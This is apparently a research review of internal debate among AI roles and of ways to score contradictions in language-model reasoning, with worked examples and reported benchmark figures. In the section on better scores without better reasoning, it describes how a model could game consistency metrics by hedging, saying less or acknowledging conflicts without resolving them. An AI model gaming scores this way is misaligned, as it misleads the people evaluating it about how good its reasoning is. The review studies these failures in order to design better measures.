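# Internal debate and adversarial roles as a way to reduce contradictions in AI reasoning

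## What internal debate is and what it is meant to fix

Internal debate is a method for improving a large language model's answers. Before the model answers, one role supports a claim, another attacks it, and a third decides. AI plays every role, and the model itself uses the result. Researchers take the role names from courts and debating contests. The supporter may be called the defender, lawyer, proponent or advocate, and the attacker the prosecutor, critic or auditor. The third role is nearly always called the judge. The best-known early versions date from 2023. The case for them rests on the claim that a model that writes a single line of argument tends to keep arguing for whatever it wrote first.

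### Why a first guess tends to survive

Models now usually write out some working before they answer. That text is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) splits its production into two stages. From a question Q the model generates reasoning R, and from Q and R together it generates an answer A:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

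A prior leaning towards one answer can bias the reasoning the model writes, the conclusion it draws from that reasoning, or both.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, describe a mechanism they call hypothesis lock-in. The opening words of a reasoning trace act as a hypothesis, and the model draws each later token from a distribution that depends on the question, the hypothesis and everything written since. Text that agrees with the opening is therefore more likely than text that contradicts it, and each agreeing sentence makes further agreement more likely. Confidence grows as agreeing text accumulates, even though that text adds no new evidence. This account is idealised. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise mid-trace, and their experiment covered only 47 questions, mainly with one small model.

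Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*. They examined 484 wrong answers that four reasoning models gave to hard mathematics problems. An AI judge with the answer key labelled 89% of them as containing an early wrong commitment that no later checking in the trace undid. Two people checked 100 of the judge's labels, with 93% agreement. The researchers then cut traces at different points and let the model continue from there. A model with 20 billion parameters reached the right answer in 17.5% of attempts when restarted just before the wrong commitment, and in 6.7% when restarted from a later passage where it was already trying to check itself. Removing the wrong commitment helped more than trying to check it, though most restarts still failed.

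The experiment most directly relevant to debate is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then let it answer again after showing it advice they had made up and attributed to a second model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. But when the researchers told it that the visible answer had come from a different model, the rates were similar (33.2% visible, 31.3% hidden). Seeing an answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when the answer was presented as its own, which is probably the best reason to have a separate role criticize an answer. However, with the first answer hidden, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as correct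 probabilistic updating would have, so an opponent may also talk a model out of a right answer.

*FoE* (2026) argues that a reasoning model's first solution is often its best, because later attempts reuse earlier wrong values and assumptions and so multiply the errors. Models do already revise their answers, however. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In a good proportion of one model's traces on competition mathematics, the model held an intermediate answer with confidence and later dropped it, before a single sentence shifted it to its final answer. Across three models, that final shift came, on average, nearer the middle of the trace than the end. Internal debate therefore needs to prompt revision where a model would otherwise settle on an error, without dislodging correct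 answers.

### Internal debate and oversight debate

A second line of research, oversight debate, uses nearly the same setup for a different purpose. Two AI debaters argue before a human, or a weaker model standing in for one, so that the judge can supervise systems that know more than the judge does.

| | Internal debate | Oversight debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues | Opposing roles, all played by AI | Two AI debaters, each with an assigned answer |
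| Who judges | Another AI role, often the same model | A human, or a weaker model in a human's place |
| Who uses the verdict | The system, as its own answer | The human who supervises the system |
| Usual comparison | One answer, or a vote among several | Consultancy: one AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent |

Oversight debate deliberately withholds information from the judge. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Judgment-of-Thought Prompting*, summarise a set-up by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which the debaters argue about a text that the judge cannot read. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the debaters argue over detective stories. One must accuse the culprit and the other must accuse an innocent suspect. Each speaks three times, and a judge who does not know the solution decides who is guilty.

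Instructions to debaters vary too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbids debaters to concede and makes winning their objective. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) asks them to adopt valid points from the other side and converge. An internal debate can end in a concession, since only the final answer matters, but a human judge who depends on hearing the best case for each side loses something when one debater gives up. A weaker model may also be a poor stand-in for a person, as the title of the 2026 paper indicates.

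### Four arrangements under one name

"Internal" debate can refer to at least four arrangements. A model can write a single text in which several voices raise objections, reply and reach a ruling. Someone can prompt one model for an answer, then for an attack on that answer, then for a ruling. Copies of one model, each with its own instructions, can run in parallel and exchange messages. Or a system can assign the roles to different models.

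Strictly, a debate is within a model only if the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produce every voice. The voices can appear in one continuous text, in responses to successive prompts, or in the outputs of separate copies of the model, though only the continuous text keeps the debate within a single trace. A debate between different models doesn't qualify, however closely they are connected.

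Prompting one model to play each role in turn can be equivalent to running separate copies of it, as Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*. If a single chat history marks where each role begins and adds that role's instructions when its turn comes, the model receives the same text at every step that a separate copy would have received, so the transcripts follow the same distribution. The proof assumes that the choice of who speaks next depends only on the visible history, that tools behave predictably, and that sampling is deterministic or shares its randomness. In tests on seven benchmarks, the single conversation performed about as well as the separate copies. The equivalence fails when roles hide information from one another. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* each debater reasons privately and the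 judge reads only the public argument, which one fully visible history cannot reproduce. The equivalence also does not extend to debates between different models, because prompts cannot turn one model into another.

That last limit matters because of shared error, a mistake that several roles make because they run on the same or similar models. A model that overlooks something as prosecutor may well overlook it as judge. Papers also differ in how they classify these systems. Xu and colleagues call a system homogeneous if all its roles use one underlying model. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, counts a difference in role descriptions as a form of heterogeneity, so three copies of one model with different role descriptions could be called either homogeneous or heterogeneous.

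### One question before three roles

Suppose circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls once around the outside of B without slipping. Does A rotate exactly three times? No, it rotates four times, though three is a tempting answer because B's circumference is three times A's. The puzzle is adapted from Liang and colleagues (2023), *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, which asks for the number of rotations. The run below is invented, but it follows the role prompts that Park and colleagues published, in which each role gets three turns.

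In the first round, the defender receives the question and an instruction to argue for yes. It writes that B's circumference is 6πr and A's is 2πr, where r is A's radius, and that 6πr divided by 2πr is three. The prosecutor receives the question and an instruction to argue for no. It writes that the distance to measure is the one A's centre travels, which is a circle of radius 4r and length 8πr, and that 8πr divided by 2πr is four. The judge reads the question and both arguments, then writes a brief analysis, a decision (the prompt rules out a tie) and feedback for each side, such as a request that the prosecutor explain why the centre's path should determine how many times A turns.

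In the second round, each advocate also reads its opponent's argument and the judge's feedback. The defender repeats that the edge of A covers a distance of 6πr along B, which is true but irrelevant. As a check, the prosecutor notes that A would turn three times along a straight track of length 6πr, and that bending the track into a closed circle adds one more turn. The judge rules that the answer is no. The advocates then make closing statements, and the judge's third ruling is the system's answer.

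The prosecutor argued against "yes" because its instructions required it, not because it had found an error. If the right answer had been yes, the prosecutor would still have had to make the best available case for a false answer, and the judge would have had to recognise that it was wrong. This requirement to object distinguishes an adversarial role from an ordinary critic. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) draws the same distinction for criminal cases. A standard critic checks whether the reasoning is sound, whereas the lawyer role must propose innocent explanations, such as self-defence, even when the prosecution's logic looks flawless. In that paper the defence lawyer attacks the model's own first judgment, so courtroom titles are a poor guide to what a role does, and it is safer to check which claim the role attacks.

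Majority vote is a much simpler way to handle the circle question. It puts the same question to a model several times and takes the most common answer. When the samples are reasoning traces, this is usually called self-consistency. Suppose the vote uses nine samples, to match the nine model calls in the debate above. Each sample is generated from the question alone, so a sound argument in one can't correct a mistake in another. If five samples divide one circumference by the other and four include the extra turn, the vote returns the wrong answer, yes. If six include it, the vote returns no, and the debate has gained nothing. In the debate, one good argument can be enough if the judge recognises it, but one persuasive bad argument can also make the judge reject an answer that most samples would have got right.

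Matching the number of calls in this way gives a rough equal-budget comparison, in which each method may use about the same amount of computation. It is rough because later calls in a debate read much more text than the question alone.

### Origins in 2023

According to Tillmann, there are three usual ways to combine several model outputs into one answer: voting, judging, and consensus, where no participant still disagrees. The earlier of the two founding designs, described in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), relied on consensus. Several copies of a model answered a question, then each read the other answers and revised its own, with no opposing sides and no judge. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy began with a total of 225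 gems and another with the correct total, 595. After reading the others' solutions, the first copy changed its answer to 560 and then to 595.

Three copies debating for two rounds answered 81.8% of arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 69.0% for a majority vote. On school mathematics the lead over voting was smaller, 85.0% against 81.0%. The debating copies also generated more text than the voting ones, since they wrote revisions as well as first answers. Du and colleagues noted that the copies agreed with each other rather readily, and that prompts that made them slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

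Liang and colleagues observed that a model asked to reflect on its own answer mostly confirmed it. They called this problem "degeneration of thought", meaning that once a model has become confident in an answer, further reflection produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. To address it, they set up a debate between an affirmative side and a negative side instructed to disagree, with a judge who could end the debate or extract an answer from it. On 200 arithmetic questions with misleading intuitive answers, including the circle puzzle, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with majority vote and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate. The researchers also found that an AI judge favoured the side that ran on the same model as itself, which complicates the case for mixing models.

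Both results belong to the models of their time, and later controlled tests, which gave simpler methods comparable resources, qualified them.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

Studies of these systems often report one kind of success as if it implied the others. The simplest kind is accuracy, which means that the final answer matches the known correct one, and most benchmark papers measure only that.

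An internal contradiction consists of two or more claims, asserted by the same model in one trace or across answers, that cannot all be true. It is unresolved if the model never acknowledges or corrects it. An open change of answer, such as the copy's move from 225 gems to 595 after agreeing with another solution, is not a fault. A knowledge conflict is a clash between supplied documents, or between a document and what the model learned in training, and a model can report one without contradicting itself. Consistency is a property of the reasoning, and it can be present when the answer is wrong or absent when the answer is right. In the traps that Chen and colleagues describe, the reasoning coherently elaborates a mistake. A majority vote can return the right answer even though the outvoted samples contradict it and nothing in the output resolves the disagreement. In a debate the roles contradict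 each other by design, so anyone scoring it has to check whether the ruling resolves the clash.

Usefulness to a human overseer is the hardest of the three to establish. An overseer needs a verdict they can rely on when there is no answer key, and a readable argument may not be what produced the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in the part of a model's reasoning trace after its answer had settled, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they did this to the part before that point, the answer stayed the same in only 61%. In the later part, the model often appeared to challenge or recheck its answer. The test covered one model on one set of mathematics problems and included no debates, but a judge role's written reasons are the same kind of model text.

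## How contradictions in reasoning can be scored

To show that internal debate reduces contradictions, researchers need a way to count them. Published measures differ in what they count as a contradiction and in what they divide that count by, so the same reasoning trace can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### Where a contradiction can lie

Two steps in the same reasoning trace may contradict each other. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues gave models short pronoun questions in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023). One question was about a cleaner who got mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". A model wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt and, two steps later, that "she" was the cleaner. A reader can spot this contradiction without knowing the right answer.

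The reasoning may also fail to support the answer. In another question, a guard admires a writer because "he" was the best at writing romantic novels. The model's explanation was that the guard admired the writer's novels, which makes "he" the writer, but its answer was the guard.

Other contradictions appear only when someone compares answers to related questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases the model refused bail at first but approved it when the record was worse. Each decision might be defensible alone, but no sensible rule would produce both. A model also contradicts itself if it gives A a probability of 0.7 and not-A a probability of 0.5, because the two should add up to 1.

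Contradiction counts should include only conflicts within a model's own reasoning, not knowledge conflicts or plain errors. If one supplied timetable lists a train at 9:40 and another lists it at 9:50, the model contradicts itself only if it relies on 9:40 in one step and 9:50 in another without comment. A wrong answer counts only if it contradicts something else the model asserts.

Liu and colleagues don't fully separate contradiction from error. They call a response self-contradictory if it meets any of these conditions:

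- every step is correct and the answer is wrong;
- at least one step is wrong and the answer is correct;
- two steps contradict each other.

One self-contradiction rate is the share of responses that meet any of three conditions: the steps are right but the answer is wrong, the answer is right but a step is wrong, or two steps contradict each other. Scoring the first two conditions requires an answer key. The first identifies a real gap between reasoning and answer, because true steps can't validly lead to a false conclusion. The second also counts some consistent responses, such as a right answer that follows a false but irrelevant remark. A wrong answer based on wrong steps isn't counted unless two of the steps contradict each other.

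Even so, accuracy alone would not have shown that GPT-3.5 contradicted itself no less often as its answers improved. On 50 questions that test for gender stereotypes, adding worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy from 56% to 72%, while its self-contradiction rate went from 28% to 32%. That rise amounts to two responses, too few to conclude that contradictions became more common.

### Counting conflicts in one trace

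Suppose a model is working out who printed a report, and its trace makes six claims:

1. Ana was in the office all morning.
2. The printer was working at nine.
3. Ben has no key to the office.
4. Ana was at the dentist's across town at ten.
5. Ben unlocked the office with his own key at eight, so claim 3 was wrong.
6. Someone printed the report at ten.

A trace with n claims contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of claims, so this trace of six claims has 15. Claims 1 and 4 conflict, and so do claims 3 and 5. The model corrects the conflict about Ben's key but never mentions the one about Ana.

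| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pair rate | Conflicting pairs ÷ all pairs | 2/15, about 13% |
| Unresolved pair rate | Conflicting pairs never acknowledged or corrected ÷ all pairs | 1/15, about 7% |
| Unresolved step rate | Steps that a later step contradicts, with no acknowledgement or correction ÷ all steps | 1/6, about 17% |

The step rate comes from *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 27 datasets in which a model must find the best explanation for some evidence. An AI judge first splits each trace into steps, keeping any existing numbering. In a separate prompt, the judge then receives the numbered steps and is asked for two lists with one entry per step. In the first list, a step scores 1 if a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. The second list records how often,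 within each step, the model recognises an error in its earlier reasoning and changes direction, which Salimi and colleagues call backtracking.

For the office trace, the first list should read 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the second 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The mark for an unresolved contradiction goes on the earlier of the two clashing steps, and the mark for backtracking goes on the step that makes the correction. The prompt treats the two as the same event, distinguished by whether the model noticed the contradiction. Under the prompt's rules, considering a suspect and rejecting him on the evidence is ordinary elimination and counts as neither. Without that rule, a careful trace that raised five suspects and ruled out four would seem to contradict itself repeatedly. Suppositions need similar treatment, because a proof that assumes a number is even in order to derive an absurdity doesn't assert that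 it is even.

Across eight language models, Salimi and colleagues found more unresolved contradictions in traces that ended in wrong answers, starting from the first steps. Backtracking around the middle of a trace was also more common when the answer was wrong, so a high backtracking count doesn't show that a model corrected itself successfully. Both results depend on the AI judge. The researchers read random samples of its output and revised the prompts accordingly, but they didn't evaluate it systematically. Their example of an early contradiction is a trace that treats one clue in a mystery as decisive and never reconsiders it. The trace relies on an unsupported premise, but no two steps obviously contradict each other, so the measure may be detecting weak reasoning as well as contradictions.

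Scoring a debate transcript also requires deciding which text to score, because the roles contradict each other by design. A fair scorer would treat the judge's ruling and the claims it accepts as the system's assertions. The scorer would count a contradiction between roles as resolved only if the ruling makes clear which claim fails. A ruling that accepts both the prosecutor's conclusion and a defence claim incompatible with it contains an unresolved contradiction, even if its final answer is right.

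Whoever finds the conflicts, human or AI, will make mistakes, and researchers measure those mistakes against labels they trust. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really conflict. Recall is the share of real conflicts that the detector flags. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

precision = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

recall = true flags ÷ (true flags + missed conflicts)

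F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a detector flags three pairs in the office trace and only one of them is a real conflict. Its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.4. Accuracy would be misleading here, because the detector labels 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, while one that never flagged anything would get 13 right. The detector would also report a contradictory pair rate of 3/15, close to the true 2/15, although two of its three flags are wrong. A plausible overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a detector works. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a detector, its F1 was well below that of human annotators.

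### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Three claims can contradict each other as a set even when every pair is consistent. An example is "Ana or Ben printed the report", "Ana didn't print it" and "Ben didn't print it". The first two can both be true if Ben printed it, the first and third if Ana did, and the last two if someone else did. The pair rate is therefore 0/3 despite the contradiction. Reasoning by elimination easily produces this pattern. A model may say that one of the suspects must be guilty, then rule out each of them in turn, many lines apart.

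Logicians had already met this problem in databases and software requirements. Hunter and Konieczny (2008), in *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets*, count groups of claims instead of pairs. A minimal inconsistent set is a group of claims that can't all be true, but that becomes consistent if any one of them goes. For a set of claims K, writing M ⊢ ⊥ for "M entails a contradiction":

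MI(K) = { M ⊆ K : M ⊢ ⊥, and no proper subset of M entails a contradiction }

The simplest score is the number of sets in MI(K). It is 2 for the office trace and 1 for the three claims about Ana and Ben.

One of Hunter and Konieczny's examples has seven formulas: a; not a; not a and c; a or d; not d; b and not b; e. It contains five minimal inconsistent sets, though Hunter and Konieczny list only the first four:

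- {b and not b}
- {a, not a}
- {a, not a and c}
- {not a, a or d, not d}
- {not a and c, a or d, not d}

The two sets of three conflict in the same way as the claims about Ana and Ben, since "not a and c" rules out "a" just as "not a" does. Checking all 21 possible pairs would flag eight of them but miss both three-way conflicts. Two of the eight are separate conflicts, and the other six appear only because "b and not b" is incompatible with everything. Counting conflicting pairs can therefore exaggerate the effect of one self-contradictory sentence and miss a conflict that arises only when several sentences are combined.

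Hunter and Konieczny also divide the blame among individual claims. Each minimal inconsistent set M has one unit of blame, which its members share equally, so a claim α receives

Σ 1/|M|, summed over every minimal inconsistent set M that contains α

In the example, "a" belongs to two sets of two claims each and scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, while "not a" belongs to one set of two and one of three and scores 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The claim "e" is in none of the sets, so it scores 0. The formula gives the same result as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint outcome among its contributors. To compute the Shapley value, one adds the claims one at a time in every possible order and averages how many minimal inconsistent sets each claim completes.

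This formula assigns a claim less blame for a conflict when many claims are needed to produce it. *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015) explains that an inconsistency is more obvious when it takes fewer claims to produce. Hunter and Konieczny illustrate this with a lottery. Believing that one ticket will win, while also believing of each ticket that it won't, is plainly inconsistent if there are three tickets but hardly troubling if there are millions. Reducing the blame in this way suits uncertain beliefs better than proofs, where a conflict ruins the conclusion whether it takes two steps to expose or ten.

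*On the measure of conflicts* (2014) describes an alternative based on the minimum hitting set, the smallest group of claims that includes at least one member of every minimal inconsistent set. The score is the size of this group, which is the fewest claims a model would have to withdraw to become consistent. The score is three in the seven-formula example.

These scores can differ widely for the same mistake. Suppose the first of six claims contradicts each of the other five, which agree among themselves. The pair rate is 5/15 and there are five minimal inconsistent sets, but the minimum hitting set contains only one claim, because withdrawing the first claim removes every contradiction. AbductionBench's unresolved step rate is 1/6, because only the first step is contradicted by a later one. If the same claim came last instead, the step rate would rise to 5/6, because a later step would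 contradict each of the other five, and the other scores would stay the same. The minimum hitting set is probably the most informative score for a debate meant to undo a bad first commitment, because it shows how many claims the model still has to retract.

Set-based scores take a lot of computation. Every measure that *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* describes requires testing whether a group of formulas can all be true, and no known method does that quickly in every case. A trace with 30 claims has 435 pairs and more than a billion possible groups. Someone also has to translate the prose into logic first, and the translation affects the result. Hunter and Konieczny treat "α" and "β" as two claims but "α and β" as one, so how a scorer divides sentences can change the number of conflicts.

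### Answers to linked questions

Fluri and colleagues avoid most of this translation by choosing the logical relation first. They write questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation, put each question to the model separately, and test whether the model's answers stand in that relation too. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Because nobody needs to know the true answers, the method is useful for forecasts and for systems that outperform people. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, for example, should give the same evaluation to a position without pawns and to its mirror image. In 200,000 such positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of cases.

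For forecasts, Fluri and colleagues scored four kinds of violation from 0 to 1 and called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Size of violation | Strong, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Gap between Pr(A) and 1 − Pr(not A) | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Largest gap between wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity, such as a sprint record that can only improve | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between forecasts and years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
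| Bayes' rule | Square root of the gap between Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) and Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The models are old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but two results still matter for designing a score. First, random variation between samples, measured by asking exactly the same question four times, accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. Second, reducing violations of one check didn't reduce violations of the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule didn't change significantly.

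The number of contradictions found also depends on how hard one searches for them. In tests of Leela, an evolutionary search for positions that maximised the discrepancy found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. A low rate on randomly chosen questions may therefore mean only that contradictions are hard to find by chance.

### Probabilities that don't fit together

The model described earlier gives A a probability of 0.7 and not-A a probability of 0.5. Suppose these are the prices of two tickets, one that pays 1 if A is true and one that pays 1 if A is false. Anyone who buys both spends 1.2 and gets back exactly 1, a certain loss of 0.2. Philosophers call such a combination of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) explains de Finetti's theorem that forecasts for a finite collection of events fit some probability distribution if and only if nobody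 can construct a Dutch book against them.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this into a score that works for many kinds of question. They imagine a market whose opening prices are the model's probabilities. A trader who moves an event's price from p₀ to p earns log p − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. The score V is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee whatever happens. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, it is

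V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, V is about 0.043, and the trader secures this amount by moving the prices to about 0.60 and 0.40. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01, roughly the score for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, so this pair fails by a wide margin. On Fluri and colleagues' scale, its violation is exactly 0.2, and only violations above 0.2 count as strong.

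The two scores also rank violations differently. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for A and not-A miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do 0.89 and 0.01, so the older negation score is the same for both pairs. V is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because the market penalises errors more heavily near certainty. This seems right, since a forecast of 0.01 for not-A is too low by a factor of eleven if its true probability is 0.11.

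Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks, including these:

- if P implies Q, then Pr(P) ≤ Pr(Q);
- Pr(P) + Pr(Q) = Pr(P or Q) + Pr(P and Q);
- Pr(P) × Pr(Q given P) = Pr(P and Q).

On questions from prediction websites, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of negation checks, 56% of paraphrase checks and 27% of conditional checks, in which one event implied another. Paleka and colleagues also compared inconsistency with forecasting error. Violations of the conditional check correlated strongly with error, at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set forecasters with more violations tended to be more accurate. The sample of forecasters was small, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

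Later work goes beyond a fixed list of checks. *Dutch Books for Language Models* looks for the profit available from a whole set of forecasts at once, which catches conflicts that no single check covers, just as minimal inconsistent sets catch conflicts that pairwise comparisons miss. Its tests on stock-market forecasts found that incoherence was common and often sizable. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) adds an adversary that searches for violations. It also separates coherence from agreement among samples, a distinction that matters for majority voting. If a model gave A a probability of 0.7 in all nine samples and not-A a probability of 0.5 in all nine, each vote would be unanimous, but the two answers would still conflict.

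### Better scores without better reasoning

The easiest way to avoid contradiction is to say less, because a trace with one claim, or an answer given without reasoning, has no pairs of claims to compare. Adding claims that contradict nothing can also lower the rate of unresolved pairs. Six more true but irrelevant claims would cut the office trace's rate from 1/15 to 1/66, even though the contradiction about Ana's location would remain.

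Scoring contradictions as a share of all pairs of claims can make a debate look more consistent than a single answer, because a debate produces much more text and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of claims. Suppose a single answer makes six claims with one unresolved conflict, and a debate makes 30 claims with ten. The single answer's rate is 1/15, about 6.7%, and the debate's is 10/435, about 2.3%. The debate would look almost three times as consistent despite having ten times as many conflicts. A comparison should therefore give raw counts and the number of claims alongside any rate, or score summaries of equal length.

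Hedging also avoids contradictions. "Ana may have been in the office" can't conflict with "Ana was at the dentist's". The equivalent in forecasting is to answer 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues note that this would pass their negation and paraphrase checks and one on expected evidence. By their formulas, it would also pass four more of their ten checks and fail the remaining three. Two of those three concern conditional probabilities, and those two had the closest correlations with forecasting error under the market-based score. Whether hedging improves a consistency score therefore depends on which checks are used.

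AbductionBench's instruction has a narrower loophole, because the judge stops counting a conflict as unresolved once the model acknowledges it. If a model noted Ana's two locations and continued without resolving the conflict, its trace would score 0. Scorers could fix this by recording acknowledgement and repair separately, and by checking whether the final answer still depends on a claim the model has withdrawn.

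Consistency scores also fail to detect a model that is consistently wrong. A forecaster that gives a false claim 0.99 and its negation 0.01 passes the negation check perfectly. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted the answers to make them more consistent with each other. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. They warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on it without forecasting any better.

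Training for accuracy may be the safer route. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which rewarding a model for correct forecasts also reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks, although consistency was not a target. The two experiments used different methods, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason to publish accuracy next to every contradiction score, along with the share of answers that hedge or decline to commit. If an AI judge does the scoring, the same applies to its precision and recall against human labels. For forecasts, a natural measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, no better than guessing, however many consistency checks it passes.

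## How well models detect contradictions and planted errors

A contradiction score is only as reliable as the method used to detect contradictions. In an internal debate, the judge role does the detecting, and it often runs on the same model that made the claims. Some researchers test models on contradictions that arise in ordinary model text, which people must first label. Others plant an error, so they already know where it is.

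### Contradictions in ordinary text

In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) prompted models to state facts a second time, because a model normally states each fact in a text only once. They asked a model for an encyclopedia-style description of a person or thing. A small extraction model then reduced each sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "he", "was born" and a date. The researchers gave the original model the text before that sentence, along with the subject and relation, and asked for a new sentence that supplied the object. ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, and then that he was born in 1960. Wikipedia gives 1957, so both were wrong. The researchers used this format because asking for a paraphrase gave the model too little freedom to contradict itself, and asking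 it simply to continue let it change the subject.

Human annotators confirmed at least one contradiction of this kind for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. The rate ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. These rates measure how often a model contradicts itself when someone makes it repeat a claim. A reader of the descriptions would have found far fewer contradictions, because the second sentences never appeared in them.

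To detect the contradictions, Mündler and colleagues showed a model both sentences, asked it to explain whether they conflicted, and then asked for a yes or no. ChatGPT's F1 was about 80% on text from each of the four models they studied. On ChatGPT's own text, the four models performed as follows:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% | 86.5% |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% | 83.7% |
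| Llama2-70B-Chat | 95.3% | 45.8% | 61.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 90.0% | 25.1% | 39.3% |

The weaker detectors seldom raised false alarms, but Vicuna-13B missed three-quarters of the contradictions. The task was fairly easy, because the detector received two sentences about the same fact, side by side. In a reasoning trace, the conflicting claims may be pages apart, and the detector has to find them before it can compare them.

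Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the harder task of deciding whether short explanations by other models were self-contradictory. Their broad definition included explanations that reached a right answer through a faulty step. Given only a yes-or-no question and six examples, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.25 on GPT-3.5's answers to questions that ran against gender stereotypes. When the researchers asked separately about particular faults, such as assuming the conclusion, citing an irrelevant cause or misreading the question, F1 rose to 0.52. That was still below the average of 0.67 for four computer science students on a sample of the same material.

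The finer categories helped in five of the six combinations of model and question set. The exception was Mistral 7B on the same anti-stereotype questions, where F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.54. Many of Mistral's failures there were explanations that stopped before reaching a conclusion, which a list of faulty steps doesn't cover well. Some of the improvement may come from the finer method's formula, which used the answer key to turn GPT-4's findings into a verdict. A judge in actual use wouldn't have that key. GPT-4's best F1 on plain contradictions between two steps was only 0.28, on a set with about 34 such cases.

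### Why a wrong trace can pass inspection

Later reasoning models still have trouble detecting their own mistakes. *RiddleBench* (2025) used QwQ 32B to check flawed solutions to riddles. The model identified the flaw in 44.1% of trials when another model had written the solution, and in 17.3% when it had written the solution itself. *RiddleBench* attributes the gap to a bias towards confirming one's own work. Shared error could also explain part of the gap, because QwQ had failed to solve every riddle in its own set but might have solved some of the riddles that the other model got wrong. If so, telling QwQ that another model wrote its solution would not help much.

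Many wrong traces also contain no contradiction to detect. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) measured how well checking a trace against itself separates wrong traces from right ones. The check reached an AUC of 74.1%, meaning it gave a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one 74.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two-thirds of the wrong traces contained no false equation, because the model had chosen a mistaken plan and carried it out correctly. For example, a trace that adds a discount to a price instead of subtracting it can be consistent throughout. On failures of this kind, the detector flagged wrong traces less often than right ones.

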